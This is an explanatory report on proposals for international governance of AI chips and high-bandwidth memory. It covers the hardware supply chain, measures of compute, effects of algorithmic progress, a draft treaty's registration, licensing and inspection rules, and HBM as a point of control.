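# Could an international body govern the supply of AI chips and memory? Proposals, precedents and obstacles

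## What does it mean to govern the supply of AI hardware?

Companies train and run modern AI systems on AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors specialised for the repetitive arithmetic these systems need. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The leading developers use hundreds of thousands of these chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. "Compute" is the usual word for both the processing power and the hardware that supplies it.

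Governing the supply of AI hardware means setting public conditions on who may obtain it, how much they may obtain, and for what use. The United States already does some of this on its own by requiring export licences for powerful chips. Whether an international body could do it for many countries is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the hardware is made.

### From a design to a data centre

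Nvidia and its main rivals design their chips and pay other firms to make them. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei, the only Chinese firm of the five, about 3%.

Chip manufacture begins with lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer upon layer. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet light, though some engineers think older machines could make them, far less efficiently. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems of all kinds in 2025, few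 enough for an official to track one by one. *Lithography systems*, from heise online, explains that ASML cannot raise that number quickly because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. Tom's Hardware reported that a third of the units that year went to China, for factories that make older kinds of chip.

The machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share lower, at 72.5%, with Samsung of South Korea at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%, but it counts revenue from all contract chipmaking, including the simple chips in televisions. TSMC's lead is not fixed, since Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest generation, known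 as 2-nanometre, on the market in early 2026, some months before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

A finished AI chip contains several pieces of silicon in one package. The H100 has one logic die, which does the arithmetic, and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and logic on a shared base, using a process it calls CoWoS.

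AI chips differ from other electronics in their packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the rest of that logic goes into products such as phones and PCs. A regulator could therefore ration packaging with little effect outside AI, whereas rationing advanced wafers would also affect the phone industry.

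Server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States mount the packaged chips on boards with networking and cooling. Most of the servers go to a few very large buyers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and Google held about a quarter.

However, these companies often rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute this way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Regulators who tracked only chip purchases would therefore learn much more about owners such as Amazon than about developers such as Anthropic.

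China is the main exception to this American, Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean chain, though its output is small so far. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that warned against selling advanced chips to China, put the country's own output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025. Chinese companies held the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of that year, according to an Epoch AI estimate relayed by chipbriefing (2026) in *Weekly*. The world total was around 20 million. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese firms rent abroad.

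### Why hardware, and not data or algorithms?

An AI system needs data, algorithms, compute and people to put them together. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, gave four reasons for regulating the hardware in particular.

Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use a chip while one user occupies it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and read their specifications. Its supply is also concentrated, since very few firms make the chips.

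Algorithms are a worse target for governance than compute because anyone can copy a published method for free, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms and talent as high, medium or low on each of the four properties. Compute scored high on all four, and no other input scored high on any. Data and algorithms both scored low on detectability, and talent scored low on quantifiability.

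The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the ranking has held up well in the literature. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, repeats all four properties.

Hardware is easier to control than the alternatives, but controlling it may not be enough. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a stolen or published model can spread among users who would go undetected under any chip rule. Some specialised systems, including military ones, also need little compute. Sastry and colleagues accept both points and would leave small-scale computing unregulated.

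The fourth property could also fade. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is already shortening and may end by the time engineers could build the more ambitious controls into chips.

### Three units

Rules about hardware need a way to count it, and three units recur.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half of an H100's peak, then in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁶ = 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this much computation poses a systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer.

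Quantities of AI hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so 100,000 TPUv7s count as 230,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and actual performance can differ.

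American export rules use total processing performance (TPP) to measure a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory, has a TPP of 15,840, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

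FLOP here measure the amount of computation done, while the other two units measure the capacity to do it. A regulator who knows how many chips a company owns can estimate the maximum size of its training runs, but cannot tell from that number whether the company trained any models.

### What if better algorithms need fewer chips?

The main objection to governing the supply of AI hardware is that the same hardware can do more every year, because researchers keep finding training methods that reach a given level of ability with less computation. A limit on chips would not stop this research.

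Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about three, and adds that the hardware itself gives about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' scores with the compute used to train them and produced a central estimate of six. That estimate is very uncertain, because repeating the calculation with different families of models gave results from one (no progress) to fifty.

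Even at the cautious estimates, the gains compound quickly. If training a model takes 10,000 chips and eleven and a half days today, then after three years of threefold annual gains, 370 of the same chips could do it in the same time. With sixfold annual gains, 46 could. American rules issued in November 2026 start to restrict a foreign data centre's service to Chinese companies at 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. Both results are well below that threshold.

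*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found, however, that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate had put a decade of algorithmic progress at a factor of 22,000. For very small training runs, the paper suggests that the factor could be as low as 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. At the scale of 2023's large models, 72% of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, someone with few chips benefits less from new methods than the headline rates imply. Progress may also come in jumps, so a threshold could hold for years and then suddenly fail.

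How much better algorithms weaken hardware limits depends on what the regulator fears. If it fears whichever system is the most capable in the world at the time, the limits keep much of their force, because a developer with more chips can use the better algorithms too. But if it fears a fixed ability, such as competent help with building a biological weapon, the hardware needed to reach that ability shrinks every year, and the regulator has to keep lowering the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a lot of hardware from the start or keep expanding. It also warns that AI may take over much of the research that produces better algorithms, which would make the hardware requirement fall faster.

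### Five powers

People use "governing compute" to mean different things, and a state might accept one of them but refuse another. A regulator could hold any of five powers.

An international body could register hardware by keeping a record of which chips exist, where they are and who has them. A register would not give anyone the right to refuse a sale or transfer. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of this kind. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

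An international body could license sales, approving or rejecting each one. The American rules of November 2026 work this way. Exporters need a licence before shipping chips that they know will go to a data centre serving Chinese-headquartered companies above the 12 million TPP line (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Licensing doesn't by itself limit the total number of chips sold, because the licensing office could approve every application.

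An international body could cap how much hardware a country, a company or the whole world may receive, however reputable the buyer. An American licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a covered chip to China and Macau to half of the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. This cap rises whenever American sales do.

An international body could allocate scarce supply by deciding whose orders come first. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers now do this themselves, through prices and long contracts. The same American policy involves a small degree of public allocation, because it bars exporters from diverting to China any factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

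Lastly, it could inspect how the chips are used after delivery. This is a separate job because a data centre that bought its chips to recommend videos can use the same chips to train a language model. The policy on sales to China covers a small part of this by requiring the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access.

Some of these powers depend on others. A cap would have little effect without a register, because nobody could tell when a country had reached its limit, and a licence that names a purpose would have little effect without inspection. Allocation also requires far more of a government than registration does, because the government must let someone else decide how much computing its industry gets, rather than just provide information.

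### Where an international body would get its authority

An international body starts with none of these powers. States create it by an agreement, usually a treaty, that sets out what it may do. In most cases, national legislatures then write the obligations into domestic law, and licensing offices, customs officers and courts apply them. If an international chip agency decided that a shipment of lithography machines should not leave the Netherlands, it would depend on Dutch officials to stop the shipment. A state that never joined would have no obligations to the agency.

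Some bodies have more power than this. The European Union's AI Act directly binds companies in every member state, and the UN Security Council can issue orders that all UN members must obey. Both powers still come from treaties that the members signed, and the United States and China can each veto Security Council orders.

The same scheme can therefore be weak or strong depending on who holds authority under it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power checks for that notice before granting access. The notice could go to the developer's own government, in which case an international body would see only what governments chose to pass on. It could instead go directly to a designated international body, which would then have its own source of information, but states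 would have to agree to that explicitly.

The concentration of the supply chain makes it easier to govern, because the laws of a few places reach most of it: the United States for design, the Netherlands for lithography, South Korea for memory, and Taiwan for fabrication and packaging. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so an ordinary treaty among UN members would not bind the island where TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing.

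## Which proposed international bodies would have power over chips?

Most of the international AI bodies that politicians, companies and researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 would have no power over chips. They would test models, write standards or host talks between governments. A few proposals cover hardware but leave the decisions to national governments acting together. The most detailed proposal for a body with power over chips is a draft treaty of November 2025, which would let an international authority register hardware, license sales, cap production and inspect use.

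### Bodies for testing, standards and talks

In May 2026 OpenAI expressed support for a US-led global body with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the likely tasks as safety benchmarks for advanced models, sharing information about risks, and coordinating policy on high-risk deployments. The list doesn't include chips or memory. This may be part of the appeal, because the United States could belong to the body alongside China and still deny China chips.

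Other industry figures made similar calls that summer. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a "global standards body", Bill Gates wanted a new global organisation for AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared standards for the most advanced models. A standards body could also write standards for hardware, such as how data centres record chip serial numbers, but this wouldn't give it the right to block chip sales.

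The United Nations has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a place to discuss it. Neither has any of the five powers over hardware. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries joined a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for working through the UN and examining whether AI needs a new institution. A framework convention usually states general aims and leaves the harder duties to later agreements, so one on AI could eventually lead to a rule on chips.

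China has also proposed a body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025 to coordinate rules and spread AI more widely. An organisation with that purpose would have more reason to help its members obtain chips than to restrict the supply.

Some advocates do not want to wait for either power. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the members of the European Union to admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Access to their customers would give these countries leverage. South Korea could also bargain with its memory chips, and the Netherlands, an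 EU member, with its lithography machines.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that authorities can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Such constraints apply to the developer, whoever owns the chips. Hardware records could help an auditor enforce them, but they do not in themselves determine who may buy chips.

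### Proposals to slow down

In 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow, or "pace", automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The letter does not specify whether those tools would act on chips, on research or on finished models.

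Amodei went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That is a goal, and limiting hardware is only one of several ways to reach it.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, who assessed the claims in the employees' letter, take a different approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. Beyond that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that could be misused. Their recommendations include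 extending the American lead over China and working on verification technology so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements.

Under this plan, a company could keep all its chips and change how it uses them, then change back within a day. A regulator would therefore need the power to inspect how the chips are used.

### Sharing chips inside a coalition

Amodei's most specific remarks on hardware are in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries. He wants the United States to expand and tighten its export controls, supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills in Congress as a first step, and asks allied governments to consider similar measures. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met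 its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

Under this plan, no new authority would have power over chips. Amodei specifies that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, so national offices would still handle licensing and would agree on whom to refuse. He does not mention memory. He has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic and would lose access to the best chips.

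Other writers have linked hardware to membership. The law and national security website Lawfare published a framework called "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out. In December 2026, the Oxford scholar Robert Trager proposed a standards organisation that would encourage trade in AI technology only between states that comply, according to a Bulgarian summary, Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*.

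Access to chips is a strong reason to join Amodei's coalition as long as outsiders cannot get good ones elsewhere. But the coalition controls behaviour by excluding countries, so if the plan worked perfectly and every country joined, there would be none left to exclude. Members would then need registers and inspections to check whether the others were keeping to the rules, and the plan does not include those powers.

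### Making chips that cannot train

More than two dozen researchers made a more radical proposal in a working paper published in October 2026. They want factories to stop making chips that can train new frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and to make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. An inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs but inference does not. Manufacturers could also set up the chips to run only approved models. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

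In terms of the five powers, this is a cap of zero on one kind of chip. A practical advantage is that a regulator could do much of its work at a small number of factories, because a data centre full of inference-only chips could not train a frontier model efficiently, whatever its owner wanted.

A halt in production would still leave the world's existing stock of AI chips, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, able to train AI models. The stock would shrink, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, but somebody would have to monitor it for the first part of a ten-year pause.

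### A draft treaty with four of the five powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full example agreement, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The parties would stop all development towards it until researchers could show that it was safe, which might take decades.

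Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency. Their draft still helps show how much authority governing chips might require. The table sorts the draft and the other hardware proposals by the five powers.

| Power | In the draft by Scher and colleagues | In other proposals |
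|---|---|---|
| Register hardware | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with updates every 90 days | The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues suggested |
| License sales | The technical body approves transfers of chips; the Executive Council approves sales of chipmaking equipment | National export controls, coordinated within the coalition that Amodei wants |
| Cap the amount | The Executive Council may limit the number of AI chips made each year | No new chips that can train, in the plan that Nautilus describes |
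| Allocate scarce supply | No rule | No rule |
| Inspect use | Continuous checks at declared sites | Research on verification tools, as Fist and colleagues recommend |

### Who would decide

The parties would form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit more. It would set policy and the budget, and approve challenge inspections of sites where one party suspects another of cheating. It would also appoint the head of the second organ, the Coalition Technical Body, for a four-year term. The technical body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use and proposing changes to the limits.

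The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the technical body. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The vetoes protect China and the United States from each other, but they also let either country keep the existing limits by refusing its consent to a change. This is a weakness because the limits may have to fall as algorithms improve.

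Other countries would take on the same duties with much less say. The Dutch and South Korean governments, for instance, control essential parts of the supply chain but would initially have no seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that states with specific leverage over AI development might join later, and leave that decision to the negotiators.

Scher and colleagues also think that, despite Taiwan's status, an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities could cover TSMC. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

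### What the members would have to do

The draft divides training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the technical body.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and wait for written approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, unless the technical body grants an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

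Further training (post-training) of models that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Training in the middle band would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre, and either could refuse. A French company training a modest model in France would need approval from both.

To enforce these rules, the members would first have to find their hardware. The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

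Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each member would put all its covered clusters into declared facilities and give the technical body a list of them, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they were, under monitoring, while a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Every planned transfer would require fourteen days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

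Inspectors would then check that nobody was using the declared chips for forbidden training. If the technical body decided its methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The technical body would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of finished chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips wear out in a few years, whereas a country that built up a chip industry and then left the agreement could supply itself for a long time. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to non-members.

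These rules would reverse current policy in two ways. China, which now faces American export controls, could expect to buy Nvidia's best chips, subject to monitoring. It would also gain a veto over the sale of a new Dutch lithography machine to South Korea or the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI, but they say little about these two consequences.

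The Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues suggest allowing enough production to replace old chips and support modest growth. They do not say who would get the chips if demand exceeded the limit. Presumably the manufacturers would still decide, and a tight limit would then push up prices and favour the richest buyers.

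The draft goes beyond the five powers by restricting research. Members would have to control or ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. The reason for these restrictions is the arithmetic of the 16-chip limit.

### Does any proposal cover RAM?

The draft's hardware articles have no rule on buying ordinary RAM, but the draft does take into account the high-bandwidth memory attached to AI chips. OpenAI's idea, as reported, and Amodei's essay do not address memory.

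It monitors the factories that make this memory, as well as those that make the logic dies. It also counts memory when deciding whether a cluster is too big. A cluster falls under the agreement if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s, even if its computing capacity is lower than theirs. Nvidia's H200 has almost exactly the H100's computing power but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would cross the line. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to train a large model across many small, undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than the number of operations per second, which remains their main measure.

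The draft's export rule might cover ordinary RAM. Members would need authorisation to sell any "advanced computer chip" to a non-member, defined as a chip made on a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. Manufacturers describe their current DRAM processes as 10-nanometre class. If the negotiators accepted that label as the measure, a phone maker in a non-member country would need the coalition's permission to import memory from a member. Sales of RAM between members would still be unrestricted, so the rule would not limit how much an AI company inside the coalition could buy from them.

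### How long would 16 H100s need?

The draft would allow an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, so the limit is safe only if 16 chips are too slow to do much harm. The time they need for a computation is the total number of operations it requires divided by the number they perform each second.

An H100 can perform at most about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable rate for a training run. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.27 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. They would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 7.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or two and a half years. With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed and would take five years. Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

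Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP within a month would take about 490 H100s at the same utilisation, roughly thirty times the number the draft permits. The draft therefore has a fair margin of safety for new models, at least with 2025 algorithms.

The margin is much thinner for retraining existing models. The ceiling for post-training is ten times lower, so the same 16 chips would reach it in about 91 days. Somebody could download an openly published model and retrain it beyond the legal limit in roughly that time, using hardware that inspectors had no record of. The 16-chip limit would slow this down, but the agreement would have to depend on informants and intelligence work to detect it.

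Progress in algorithms would erode the rest. After three years of threefold annual gains, 16 H100s could match the ability of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 34 days instead of two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Without these restrictions, they argue, the limit would have to keep falling until it reached consumer computers. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think nobody should.

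### Is the limit too low?

Developers had already exceeded the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP when Scher and colleagues wrote it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times higher, and developers may still train models that exceed it. The draft would ban training general-purpose models above its ceiling, which would also prevent any benefits those models might have brought.

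Scher and colleagues accept that loss. They reply that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous or can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would rather bear the expense of a ceiling set too low than risk one set too high, which could be fatal. They also want the ceiling to leave a margin for algorithmic progress made before any agreement starts. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could raise the ceiling later if the Council agreed.

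How convincing this is depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects larger models to help with safety research, would find the ceiling very hard to defend.

The 16-chip limit on clusters poses a more practical problem, because many universities and medium-sized companies would own enough chips to fall under the agreement. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two servers. The draft's limit works out at about 253,000 TPP, roughly one forty-seventh of the threshold in the American rules of November 2026.

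Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power use. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. States would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and police work.

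A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but it would defeat the purpose, because a developer with 750 H100s, about the level of the American rule, could reach the draft's training ceiling in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight. They point out that very few individuals own 16 such chips and that nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old game consoles. That answers the concern about hobbyists, but a university with three servers in a basement would still have to declare or move them.

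Critics may also object to the surveillance, since the agreement would centralise AI hardware and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these measures. They consider the present course more dangerous, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards, but the draft gives the most intrusive powers to two governments, one of which is a one-party state.

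Another criticism is that the limit may already be too generous. The draft lets people run existing models with few restrictions because the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by itself. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training. By late 2026 Fist and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they were less sure how much it would accelerate AI's capabilities. If they are right about the trend, an agreement signed now would need to cover the running of models from the start, and inspectors would have to judge what thousands of chips were computing as well as whether they were being used for training.

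## Can memory purchases be used to control AI development?

Whether memory purchases can be used to control AI development depends on the kind of memory. An AI chip contains a fixed number of stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and three companies make nearly all of them. A regulator who knew how many stacks those companies sold could estimate roughly how many AI chips the world can build. Ordinary RAM goes into phones, cars, PCs and servers, so its sales can't be used to make the same estimate. Only HBM has had a real test as a point of control, through US restrictions on its export to China since December 2024.

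### Why AI chips need fast memory

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which the chip has to fetch from memory before it can calculate with them. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters just fits into an H100 chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce the next word for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the memory's maximum speed of 3,350 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the processor is idle for the rest of the time.

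Operators waste less time by producing words for many users each time the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, and training also uses each parameter for many examples at once. Engineers worried about slow memory well before modern AI. In 1994, William Wulf and Sally McKee called the problem the "memory wall" because processors were gaining speed much faster than memory. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so no large company could tolerate leaving them idle 90% of the time.

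HBM uses the same basic memory cells as the DRAM in a PC, but manufacturers connect them differently. In a PC, the memory chips sit on a module that plugs into the main circuit board, some distance from the processor. To make HBM, the manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies and links them with tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom manages the flow of data. A silicon base joins the stack to the processor and has room for far more wires than a circuit board.

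Most of the difference in speed comes from the number of data connections. A typical PC module has 64, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, or about 51 gigabytes a second in total. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most AI chips sold in 2025, has 1,024 connections at up to 9.6 gigabits a second, or about 1,230 gigabytes a second. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the number of connections. Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026 and runs each connection at 11.7 gigabits a second, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). That gives nearly 3,000 gigabytes a second per stack.

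The packaging also matters for regulation because nobody can add HBM to a finished AI chip. The amount in each model of chip is therefore fixed and public, whereas a technician can add RAM to a server, or move it to another, in a few minutes.

HBM is expensive too. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, put it at half the total cost of an H100.

### Who makes HBM?

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market shares change quickly even though the same three companies remain the suppliers. The three also lead the overall DRAM market, where Samsung had 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in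 Q3* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company, came fourth with 9%.

Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, therefore collect more than four-fifths of HBM revenue. Unlike Taiwan, South Korea could join a treaty in the usual way. But a rule that applied only in South Korea would miss some of the production. Micron plans to start shipping from a new plant in Taiwan in mid-2027 and to package HBM in Singapore from the first half of that year (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*). Samsung and SK Hynix also run memory factories in China. An international register would have to cover all three companies' plants in every country.

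### Counting chips by counting stacks

Suppose memory makers sell 10 million stacks of HBM in a year and report every sale. Dividing 10 million by the number of stacks in each chip gives the largest number of chips that anyone could make from them.

| Chip | HBM stacks | HBM capacity | Most chips from 10 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 80 GB | 2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 128 GB | 1.25 million |
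| Google TPUv7 | 8 | 192 GB | 1.25 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 288 GB | 1.25 million |

The limit is loose because chip designs differ in how much computing power they provide per stack. The same stacks would yield 2 million H100-equivalents if they all went into H100s, but about 2.9 million if they all went into TPUv7s, each of which counts as 2.3 H100s. Newer stacks also hold more data and deliver it faster, so a register would have to record each stack's generation and capacity as well as the number of stacks.

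Manufacturing losses reduce the number of AI chips that a given supply of HBM can produce. If only seven in ten packaged chips worked, 10 million stacks would yield 875,000 eight-stack chips instead of 1.25 million. Some HBM also goes into processors for scientific computing, which lowers the number further. A regulator who wanted a safe upper limit would ignore both effects and accept an overestimate.

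Stockpiles are another problem because a company can buy stacks in one year and use them in the next, so one year's sales do not limit that year's chip production. A regulator can still calculate the maximum total production since a starting date if it knows total sales since then and how many stacks were in warehouses at the start.

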